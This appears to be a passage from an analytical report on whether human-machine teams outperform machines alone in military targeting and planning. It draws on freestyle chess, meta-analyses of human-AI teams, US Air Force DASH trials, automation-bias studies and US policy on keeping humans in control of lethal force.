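The team lacks knowledge of the particular case. Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered types from around the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have, so they were broad enough to include a Tornado. Someone could have narrowed them before the war. A mistake in such a rule is also worse than one officer's bad decision, because every battery that uses the rule repeats it.

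Freestyle chess gives this approach some support, since much of the human contribution came from preparation. But the people who had prepared were usually still there during the game. In the decisive game of 2005, Stephen had planned a queen move for move 18. The pair told ChessBase that when they checked it at the board, they found a different queen move that would keep Black's rook off a useful square, so they played that instead. When Flyingfatman surprised Mission Control in the 2007 final, no human was there to notice that the engine's preparation no longer applied.

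As with Work's list of naval targets, a weapon that follows rules set in advance is not a centaur in the chess sense, because no human makes a choice after seeing the situation. The drone that completes a firing sequence after a pilot has ordered the shot qualifies. A commander who authorises a system to attack any hostile missile in an area for the next ten minutes falls between these cases. The closest chess parallel is an entrant in the 2014 Freestyle Battle who left a whole round to an engine, and the organisers counted those games as engine games. Centaur victories are therefore not evidence for this kind of delegation, although it may still be the best option available when missiles are arriving.

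### Which tasks have a similar tempo

The table converts the time in each example into a number of freestyle chess moves, at 105 seconds per move. The long-range figure is the time until the two aircraft meet, so the real limit is shorter.

| Task | Time for one choice | Freestyle moves |
|---|---|---|
| One control adjustment in a dogfight | 0.1 seconds | 0.001 |
| Stopping one Mach 6 missile | 14 seconds | 0.1 |
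| The Patriot crew's decision on the Tornado | About 1 minute | 0.6 |
| Firing in long-range air combat | Under 167 seconds | Under 1.6 |
| Striking a launcher that stops for ten minutes | 3 minutes | 1.7 |
| Planning a day's air operations over three days | 72 hours | About 2,500 |

Decisions to fire at long range and strikes on moving targets match the tempo of freestyle chess most closely. Work's example of a mission commander who adjusts the next salvo of missiles after learning what happened to the last is as close a match, provided there are a few minutes between salvos. In any of these cases, an officer has time to compare a few options and ask the machine about them, which is roughly what ZackS did. But if he has to handle ten targets at once, three minutes gives him only 18 seconds for each.

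Planning is closer to correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and human ideas remained useful longest. A staff can question the machine's assumptions, look for information it lacks and test several plans before choosing one. Experiments with planners are needed to show whether the staff then chooses better than the machine, since having time to override it does not guarantee a better decision.

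## What have tests of human-machine teams outside chess found?

People usually do better with a machine than without one, but on average the team does worse than the better partner working alone. Teams have tended to beat both partners only when the person alone was better than the machine alone. The American military's recent trials suggest that AI helps staff officers work much faster. But none of the trials seems to have comparable published results for people alone, the machine alone and the two together, so at best they show that officers do better with AI than without it.

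### The average of 106 experiments

Researchers have tested human-AI teams on tasks such as identifying birds, classifying satellite images and spotting fake hotel reviews. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 of these experiments into one analysis. They searched three databases for work published between January 2020 and June 2023, found 5,126 papers and kept 74. Each experiment had to measure the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many studies don't test the AI alone, so, like Kasparov's match at León, they can't show synergy.

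The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy or quality, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale, Hedges' *g*. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores typically differ from the average by 10 points and the team averages 5 points more than people alone, *g* is about 0.5. To measure synergy, the researchers compared the team with the human alone or the AI alone, whichever did better in that experiment.

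| Comparison | Which results | Average *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the human alone | All | +0.64 |
| Team against the better partner | All | −0.23 |
| Team against the better partner | Human better alone | +0.46 |
| Team against the better partner | AI better alone | −0.54 |
| Team against the better partner | Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Team against the better partner | Creating something, such as text | +0.19 (could be chance) |

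In more than 95% of the teams, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Nearly all the teams were therefore centaurs, the arrangement Robert Work wanted for commanders. On average, the teams did worse than one of the partners would have done alone.

The results varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to how any particular team will perform. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs that favourable results on augmentation are more likely to be published, so +0.64 may be too high. They found no such signs for synergy. Because they required each partner to be tested alone, they excluded tasks that one partner can't do at all, which would include some military tasks. The participants were mostly doctors, students, paid online workers and the like, and they did not face an enemy.

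### Why it matters who is better alone

One research group used the same interface and the same pool of participants to test two tasks, identifying birds and spotting fake reviews. The AI was right 73% of the time on both, but people were much better at identifying birds.

The last two rows of the table are estimates for cases where only one partner was right. They assume that the partners' errors were independent, and that the team was right whenever both partners were right and wrong whenever both were wrong.

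| | Fake hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Team | 69% | 90% |
| Always following the better partner, when only one is right | 69% | 61% |
| The team's actual choices, when only one is right | 60% | 86% |

With the reviews, people chose the right partner in 60% of these cases, while always following the AI would have been right in 69%. A perfect judge of whom to believe would have scored 88% overall, 15 points more than the AI, but people couldn't reliably tell which of the AI's answers were wrong. The managers in Shoresh and Loewenstein's chess experiment had the same problem once one adviser was much stronger than the other.

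Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation, which is that people who usually stick with their own answers lose little accuracy when they are better than the machine and a lot when they are worse.

Whether a human helps or hinders a machine at a military task can depend on the conditions. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* describes an older test in which a program that looked for a surface-to-air missile worked well in perfect conditions but very poorly in a new setting. The program worked alone, so the test doesn't directly measure how teams perform. But an officer who would have worsened the results in perfect conditions might have been indispensable in the new setting, if he had noticed that the conditions had changed.

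### Newer experiments

The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = +0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35).

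The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because the rest did not include the AI working alone. So for more than 90% of all the comparisons, there is no way to tell whether adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone.

In chess, people added less as machines improved. The change from −0.23 to −0.35 is too weak to show that the same is true outside chess, because the margins of error overlap and the two analyses cover almost entirely different studies. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the agents' work.

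The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than people or models alone, because their different mistakes cancelled out. This is good evidence that people can add something to a machine, but weaker evidence for centaurs, because mistakes can cancel out when somebody pools the answers by a fixed rule, with no person making the final choice.

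### The US Air Force's planning experiments

The closest military equivalent is the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments the US Air Force began in Las Vegas in 2025. Software teams, mostly from private companies, spend about two weeks building AI tools. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation, try the tools in a simulated conflict. MASH, a larger event in May 2026, joined the tools for three functions into one sequence.

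| Trial | People alone | Machine alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 (2025) | Tested | Errors about as common as people's | Seven times faster, with three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2 (July 2025): matching weapons to targets | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds; errors about as common as people's | Tested, but no separate accuracy figure published |
| DASH 3 (September 2025): full plans | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable | Under a minute; 97% viable for the best tool | No separate figure published |
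| MASH (May 2026): three functions in sequence | One task in 50 to 60 minutes, by one officer's account | No figure published | Five or six tasks in the same time, by the same account |

The Air Force's DASH 1 experiment gives the clearest evidence of augmentation. American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, and were seven times faster with the AI, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Because everyone used the AI second, some of the improvement may have come from practice, but practice alone is unlikely to explain a gain that large.

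In DASH 2, people-only teams competed against teams with AI, as The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* confirms. The published speed figures are harder to interpret because they differ. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the AI was about 400 times faster, which matches the time per plan in the table: 320 seconds for people and 0.8 seconds for the AI. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave a figure of 16 times in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, but he may have been measuring a different part of the process.

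The number of plans a tool produces is a poor measure of its success. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read the solutions to a single problem. Only about 70% of one company's solutions were valid, and at that rate about 90 of the 300 would be unusable. An example in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* is a plan that used infrared-guided weapons in the wrong weather. The tools ranked their solutions, so it would be more useful to know how often the top-ranked one worked, just as a chess engine is judged by its best move rather than by how many moves it considered.

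In DASH 3, people and machines made plans for problems that included carrying out an air strike, moving aircraft whose base had been damaged, and protecting a drifting navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the official account by Henley, reports that 48% of the plans people made were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97% of the best machine's plans.

The comparison was hard on the people, as Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers chose problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone had about 20 pages of documents to learn beforehand, and people forgot or misremembered them under pressure. The AI tools had received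 the same documents and retained everything in them. But the company with the 97% tool had first cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the written passages into a form its software could use. The 97% score was also the highest among several tools, selected after the test.

Even so, if the Air Force believed these numbers, it would have to ask what its officers were adding. If they only screened out the machine's unviable plans, they could raise the 97% viability rate by at most three points. They might still add a lot by choosing well among the viable plans, but the published figures don't measure that.

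Wrongly rejecting a plan may also do less harm here than wrongly overriding an engine does in chess. If the machine offers ten viable plans and an officer wrongly rejects one, he still has nine, so his checks can be useful even if he is often wrong. This works only if he can recognise a bad plan more reliably than he can write a good one. The Air Force could test that by giving officers a mixture of good and bad plans to judge.

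The 2026 events have added little to these numbers. The MASH figure comes from one captain, who compared his team's work with the tool to its work a week earlier. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later DASH event in which researchers compared runs with and without the companies' tools. It gives no results and mentions no runs by the machine alone.

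### Targeting with Maven

The evidence on the Maven targeting system is thinner still. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeats a comparison by a Georgetown University research centre. Twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

If this is right, Maven saves a great deal of labour. But the two groups worked about twenty years apart, with different sensors, communications and tasks, so it is hard to know how much of the saving came from the AI. The smaller group performed only about as well as the larger one, so the comparison is not evidence of better decisions. No one reported how well Maven would have performed without the twenty people.

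During the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took. Nobody seems to have published how many of the resulting targets were wrong or how often officers rejected them.

### Do people know when to ignore the advice?

A centaur works well only if the person follows good advice and rejects bad advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice that deserves trust. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 accepted a false classification. The American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By Kahn and colleagues' account, its crew made the opposite error, rejecting the Aegis system's correct identification of the aircraft.

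Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this kind of judgement on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant did the following:

1. They learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by details such as the shape of the tail, and practised five times with feedback.
2. They identified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden.
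3. After most answers, they saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.
4. They kept their answer or switched.

People who knew the least about AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after getting its advice. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

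The experiment shows how readily people defer, but not whether they defer at the right moments. The researchers decided at random whether each recommendation would be correct, so switching was sometimes a mistake and sometimes an improvement. This also means the experiment can't show synergy, because it measured people alone and people with advice, but the "AI" had no ability of its own to measure.

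Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and looked at whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. For only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

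The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how well tested the adviser was. They switched 8.5% of the time when it had been tested extensively and 4.6% of the time when it had not. The civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference between the cadets and the civilians, but they can't prove it. The cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians, and were better at the task. When practicing, the cadets got 77% right and the civilians 52%, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, but the difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

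They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people distrust good advice more than they accept bad advice. That figure is probably much too high. The cadets made 2,360 identifications, 44% of them with AI advice, and about 519 of those advised identifications (half) were in the easier rounds. The published rates are based on 516, so they seem to count cadets as rejecting advice even when they kept a first answer that the AI had agreed with.

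Automation bias may get worse as machines improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen a tool succeed a hundred times has little reason to check it the next time, so he is less likely to catch the rare errors it still makes.

### Is there evidence for Kasparov's claim about process?

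Outside chess, the best support for the idea that process can matter more than strength comes from how teams divide the work.

In most of the experiments, the human and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the human made the final choice. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments, out of more than 100, that assigned separate parts of the task to each partner in advance. Those teams did slightly better than the better partner (*g* = +0.22), but the margin of error was far too wide to rule out chance. In the newer collection, Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the work was associated with better results in both comparisons. This doesn't prove that the division caused the improvement, because researchers may divide the work mainly on tasks that split neatly, and those could be easier for teams anyway.

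The evidence on explanations is mixed. In the 2024 analysis, showing people the AI's reasons or its level of confidence made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with greater augmentation. Some of the tools in DASH 2 explained their rankings. DefenseScoop reported that this gave battle managers more confidence, but that confidence is useful only if the rankings are right.

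Air Force officials credit MASH's results partly to a shared interface, which looked the same whichever company's software was running behind it. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* also reports a remarkable increase in the number and quality of plans in the second week. By then the developers had changed the software in response to complaints, and the operators had practised for a week. Any of these could have helped. To isolate the interface's effect, the organisers would have had to give some teams the new interface and others the old one, with the same software and amount of practice.

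In DASH 3, the company with the best tool had put a lot of human work into preparing the data. This resembles the opening preparation that helped ZackS win in 2005. In both cases people improved the result before the contest began, but neither case shows that they were needed during it.

Nobody seems to have tested Kasparov's whole formula outside chess. A test would need at least four groups, because experienced and inexperienced officers would each have to be tested with a good procedure and a poor one. If process matters more than strength, the inexperienced officers with the good procedure should beat the experienced officers with the poor one. The existing experiments suggest that relative strength matters more, but few of them varied the process much, so they were unlikely to find a large effect of process.

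### What a fair test would need

Vaccaro and colleagues ask researchers to agree on standard tasks, minimum quality, incentives, ways of working and measures of performance, and to report results for the human alone, the AI alone and the team in every study. A military equivalent of a freestyle tournament would need all of this and several other things.

1. It should include people alone, the best available machine alone (as Robert Haddick proposed), and teams using that same machine.
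2. It should also include a purely automatic team, in which a program chooses between several machines' plans. Otherwise a team could win because it had more software, as may have happened in the 2014 Freestyle Battle.
3. Every side should get the same information, computing power and time, on problems it has not seen before. If the same officers work both with and without the machine, half should start with it and half without.
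4. The officers should know both the tool and the type of problem well. Most participants in DASH 3 were trained in air operations but had to solve problems outside that training, so their scores don't show how well planners do on familiar ground.
5. The enemy should be able to deceive, to do things the software's designers did not plan for, and to win.
6. The organisers should settle the scoring beforehand, including how much a civilian death or a lost ship counts. The judges should not know who made each plan.

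The later DASH event in 2026 partly included the fifth element, because the rules of engagement changed while the operators were working. Ohlund has said the programme is moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. People seem most likely to help with such problems, which are also the hardest to score.

A fair test would also have to be large. Suppose 90% of the machine's plans are valid and 93% of the team's are. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, the organisers would need about 1,350 plans from each side. That would take each side nearly 70 hours of simulation at the DASH 2 rate of 20 problems an hour. After one hour, the expected number of valid plans would be 18 for the machine and 18.6 for the team.

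Rare disasters are harder still to measure. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that keeping people involved may be worthwhile if they prevent a few disastrous errors, even if they lower average performance. But 300 runs without a disaster would show only that the true rate is probably below 1%. At a rate just under that, a system that makes thousands of recommendations in a war could still cause dozens of disasters. The organisers would do better to plant such errors, for example by marking a hospital as a command post, and count how many the officers catch and how many sound plans they reject.

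## Which reasons for human control do not depend on the chess result?

Legal responsibility, moral accountability and political authority would remain reasons for human control even if machines alone fought better than any human-machine team. Public and allied consent might not, because people could change their minds if they saw evidence that machines fought better alone. Only the moral reason clearly calls for a person to approve each attack. A court can hold a commander responsible for a machine he activated an hour earlier, and a government can control a war without choosing the targets. American policy is based on both performance and responsibility, and it does not require a person to approve every target.

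### What a person adds besides skill

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a mistake Ramos made as a US Army Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and both his snipers and his machine-gun team reported movement. He authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

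Judged on performance, the episode favours the machine. Ramos thinks that software comparing the sensor feeds might have noticed a contradiction. He still wants a person to decide, mainly because he believes machines lack the judgement for close ground combat. Better machines could prove him wrong about that, but accountability would remain a reason for human control. His commander knew at once whom to question, and Ramos could explain himself and accept a punishment.

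| Reason for human control | What it requires | If machines alone fought better |
|---|---|---|
| Legal responsibility | Somebody who answers for the attack | Survives, but he need not approve each target |
| Moral accountability | Somebody who decides to kill and understands what that means | Survives, at a cost in lives |
| Political authority | A government that can start, limit and stop the fighting | Survives |
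| Public and allied consent | Whatever voters and allies insist on | Survives only while they insist |

### Legal responsibility

The laws of war bind states and people. A commander must distinguish soldiers from civilians, take precautions, and call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive. A court can try a commander who ignores these duties, but trying a program would achieve nothing. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Even if a more accurate machine made fewer mistakes, someone would still have to answer for them.

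Making someone responsible for a strike doesn't give him control over it. Early in the 2026 war against Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their records listed as a military site, reportedly because the data were out of date. An officer who approves such a strike may have no way of knowing that the record is wrong. If the law blames whoever gave the last approval, it may punish someone who could not have prevented the mistake instead of the people who could have.

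*The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Sanchez and Castro, 2026) considers oversight throughout a system's life cycle as one remedy. That seems fairer, since it also covers the people who design, test and maintain the system. But it weakens the legal case for having a person present at the attack, because much of the responsibility would lie with people who did their work months earlier.

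### Moral accountability

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told NOTUS that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". On this view, nobody should be killed unless a person has weighed that life and judged the killing justified. Proof that a machine fights better would not satisfy this requirement, because a machine may pick the right target every time without making that judgment.

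The obvious objection is that people die when a human chooses targets less accurately than the machine would. Suppose that in 1,000 attacks, the machine alone would hit the wrong people 10 times, and officers choosing targets with its advice would do so 30 times. Leaving the choice to the officers then means 20 more attacks on the wrong people, and it may not console the victims' families that someone with a conscience made the choice. Officers who can only veto the machine's choices can't add wrong attacks, but they may spare a launcher that goes on to kill people. When a missile is on its way, deciding too slowly whether to veto can do as much harm as a wrong veto.

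Somebody who holds the moral view can accept these extra wrong attacks, but should say how many are acceptable. It is consistent to refuse to let machines decide, however many extra wrong attacks result, though few governments at war would keep refusing. Most of the extra attacks can be avoided under the legal argument. If a commander authorises the machine and answers for what it does, the army makes 10 wrong attacks and still has somebody to hold responsible.

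On the moral view, some existing human-machine teams are also unacceptable. An officer who spends 20 seconds approving a name on a list, as Israeli officers reportedly did in Gaza, has hardly considered whether the person should be killed. If that is all the human does, the army may accept his errors without getting the moral judgement that was supposed to justify them.

### Political authority over escalation

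Proof that machines fight better would show that they are better at reaching a goal, but not who should choose the goal or decide whether it is worth a wider war. An excellent automated force could win a battle that its government had wanted to avoid, and the stronger the force, the more serious that mistake would be.

Acting on this reason also causes little delay, because political decisions are rare. Requiring a president to approve extending the war to another country causes one delay, compared with perhaps a thousand if an officer must approve each of a thousand strikes.

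That one delay could still be disastrous. A leader may be dead or unreachable in the first minutes of an attack. A government can delegate the decision beforehand, but then the machine may act in circumstances that nobody foresaw.

Politicians seem least willing to take this risk with nuclear weapons. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would ban the use of AI and autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A separate bill from Senator Gillibrand would ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the draft would not. Under the draft, a president could therefore keep the final decision while relying on software to choose the targets.

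Senator Ruben Gallego made a different argument about authority. He told NOTUS that taking people out of these decisions makes it easier to kill, and therefore easier to go to war. A government that needs thousands of people to carry out its attacks depends on their willingness, and some may object, resign or refuse. Better machines would make this worry more serious. But reluctant officers can slow a justified war as well as an unjustified one, and a legislature that wants to restrain a president has more precise ways to do it.

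### Public and allied consent

A democracy needs voters to support its wars and recruits to fight them. It may also need allies to lend bases, share intelligence and send troops. If voters, recruits or allies insist on human control, the government has a practical reason to keep it, whether or not their beliefs about the machines are correct.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) attributes Americans' trust in their armed forces to an unbroken chain of command and accountability that begins with the democratic process. If that is correct, an army that broke the chain might lose the public's trust even while winning.

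But consent depends on what people believe, and proof that machines fight better could change it. In survey experiments for *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons fell when he told them the weapons would protect American troops. Allies' reactions are less clear, since they have their own laws and voters.

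If the public opposes letting machines decide because it is wrong about a fact, such as which system hits fewer civilians, it is fair to object that the government should correct the mistake rather than let people die to humour it. The objection is weaker if people know the facts and still don't want machines to decide. An ally that closes a base over the issue also does military damage, which could outweigh whatever the machines gain in accuracy.

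### The case for machines in command

Sparrow and Henschke challenge the assumption that the ethical reasons all favour a human in charge. They expect minotaurs, teams in which a machine directs people, because thinking is easier to automate than physical work and because competition will favour the side that decides faster. They also think this could happen without anyone ordering it. People tend to trust software that has proved reliable, and a machine connected to many sensors will often detect more than they do, so they gradually come to treat its advice as orders. Many future teams would then be minotaurs, even if armies still called them centaurs.

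Sparrow and Henschke point to Amazon's warehouses, where software tells workers what to fetch and where to find it. The software chooses storage locations to save the most time, so the workers could not find the goods without it. Sparrow and Henschke also suspect that some military centaurs are already minotaurs. Their example is the US Army's automated gun for shooting down rockets and mortar shells, which Paul Scharre had cited as a model centaur. An operator must authorise each engagement but is unlikely to contradict the machine.

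A commander has a duty not to expose his soldiers to needless risk. If a machine would cause fewer friendly-fire deaths, that duty is a reason to put it in charge. Sparrow and Henschke then consider three objections:

- **Respect.** Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means, and a machine that sends soldiers to die cannot respect them as anything more.
- **Arbitrary power.** In the republican tradition, people are free only if those with power over them must justify its use. A machine cannot take part in giving and weighing reasons.
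- **Blame.** Parents whose child dies on a machine's orders may want to know who is responsible.

They see merit in the first two reasons but reply that human command has much the same problems. Soldiers agree to serve larger purposes when they enlist, and their officers don't always owe them an explanation. They also expect the law to assign blame to a human higher up the chain of command. They still find it hard to dismiss the sense that a machine should not have the authority to send people to their deaths.

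That intuition is awkward for an army that wants autonomous weapons but not automated officers. Sparrow and Henschke point out that if a machine may not tell a soldier what to do, it is hard to see why it may kill an enemy. Most people would probably find it worse to be shot by a machine than to take orders from one, which weakens the possible reply that command is a special relationship a soldier has with his officer and not with his enemy.

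Scharre discussed the question with Sparrow on a US Army War College podcast in June 2023, but nobody seems to have published a full rebuttal. Scharre's original case for centaurs was partly that machines struggle with context and moral judgement. Sparrow and Henschke answer that the context sometimes makes the judgement easy, because every enemy submarine or tank in a given area may be a legitimate target.

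This answer works better at sea than in a city. Sparrow and Henschke expect rubble and stairs to stop robots from moving through a city. Ramos gives the example of a child crouching by the road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and expects a machine to be unable to judge which. If these predictions are right, infantry will need humans for both physical tasks and judgement for some time, while machines may take over much of the command of ships and air defences.

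Sparrow and Henschke also concede that the label depends on where one draws the team's boundary. A machine might lead a squad under a human officer, and even a machine general would presumably take its war aims from a civilian government. Such an army could satisfy the legal and political reasons for human control, but not someone who thinks a person must make each decision to kill.

James Johnson, who studies strategy at the University of Aberdeen, also expects machines to gain authority that nobody formally gave them. In *The AI Commander* (2024), he argues that the psychology of working with machines will make AI a strategic actor in practice. He therefore doubts that armies can use AI to correct human failings in combat and still keep meaningful human control. Sparrow and Henschke agree with much of this, but they think a machine's command might be justified if it wins battles and saves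 soldiers, while Johnson sees it as a danger to guard against.

His earlier article *Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (2022) argues that AI cannot reliably replace people in understanding a strategic situation, and that human involvement becomes more important as AI spreads. That argument is largely about performance, so proof that machines understand such situations better than people would refute it. The worry that a human may be only nominally in charge would remain even then.

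### What US policy requires

The main American rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not clearly define "appropriate", and it covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, adds that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

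The official who spoke to NOTUS said that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop", which usually means that the weapon can't fire without a person's input. The directive itself is looser than that, and looser than Robert Work's 2016 promise that a human would make every offensive decision to use lethal force.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. In mid-August the Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 text unchanged. No newer version seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 wording is the latest known.

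The memorandum says the update must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. It also tells agencies to prevent companies from disabling or altering systems that American forces depend on. This protects the government's authority over its suppliers, but does not settle how much a commander may leave to the machine. The memorandum's section on accountability covers censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, not targeting. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* discusses the further choice to place accountability for AI within the chain of command instead of with outside regulators.

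The Senate committee's draft bill would put more into law. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep lethal force under human authority. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress in late October to include such limits in the final bill.

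The table separates rules that rest on how well a system works from those that rest on who answers for it or controls it.

| Rule | Source | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons must allow appropriate human judgement | Directive 3000.09 | Both |
| Commanders and operators must take care and follow the law of war | Directive 3000.09 | Responsibility |
| Weapons must have proved themselves in realistic conditions | Directive 3000.09 | Performance |
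| AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable | NSPM-11 | Performance and authority |
| Systems must record the data and logic behind target selection | Senate draft | Mainly responsibility |
| Operators must be able to supervise and stop a system | Senate draft | Both |
| AI must not decide to launch a nuclear weapon | Senate draft | Authority |

If machines alone proved better, the performance rules would not prevent their use. Whoever authorised an attack would still have to follow the law of war. The rule on human judgement might or might not stop machines from acting alone, because officials could decide that less judgement had become "appropriate" without rewording the directive. The nuclear ban would still apply, since it makes no exception for machines that perform well in tests.

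Pressure to rely more on machines is growing. The Pentagon wants a new command for drones and robots to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The memo's mission statement refers to building cost-effective unmanned forces quickly and does not mention human judgement. The Senate draft would have the Pentagon's independent testing office check autonomous weapons against adversaries who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

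Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version of the directive, told NOTUS that he is not very worried about the update, because he trusts the armed forces to want weapons that work. He would still like Congress to write into law that humans are central to decisions about using force. Wanting weapons that work gives an army much less reason to keep a person in charge of a reliable weapon than to reject an unreliable one.
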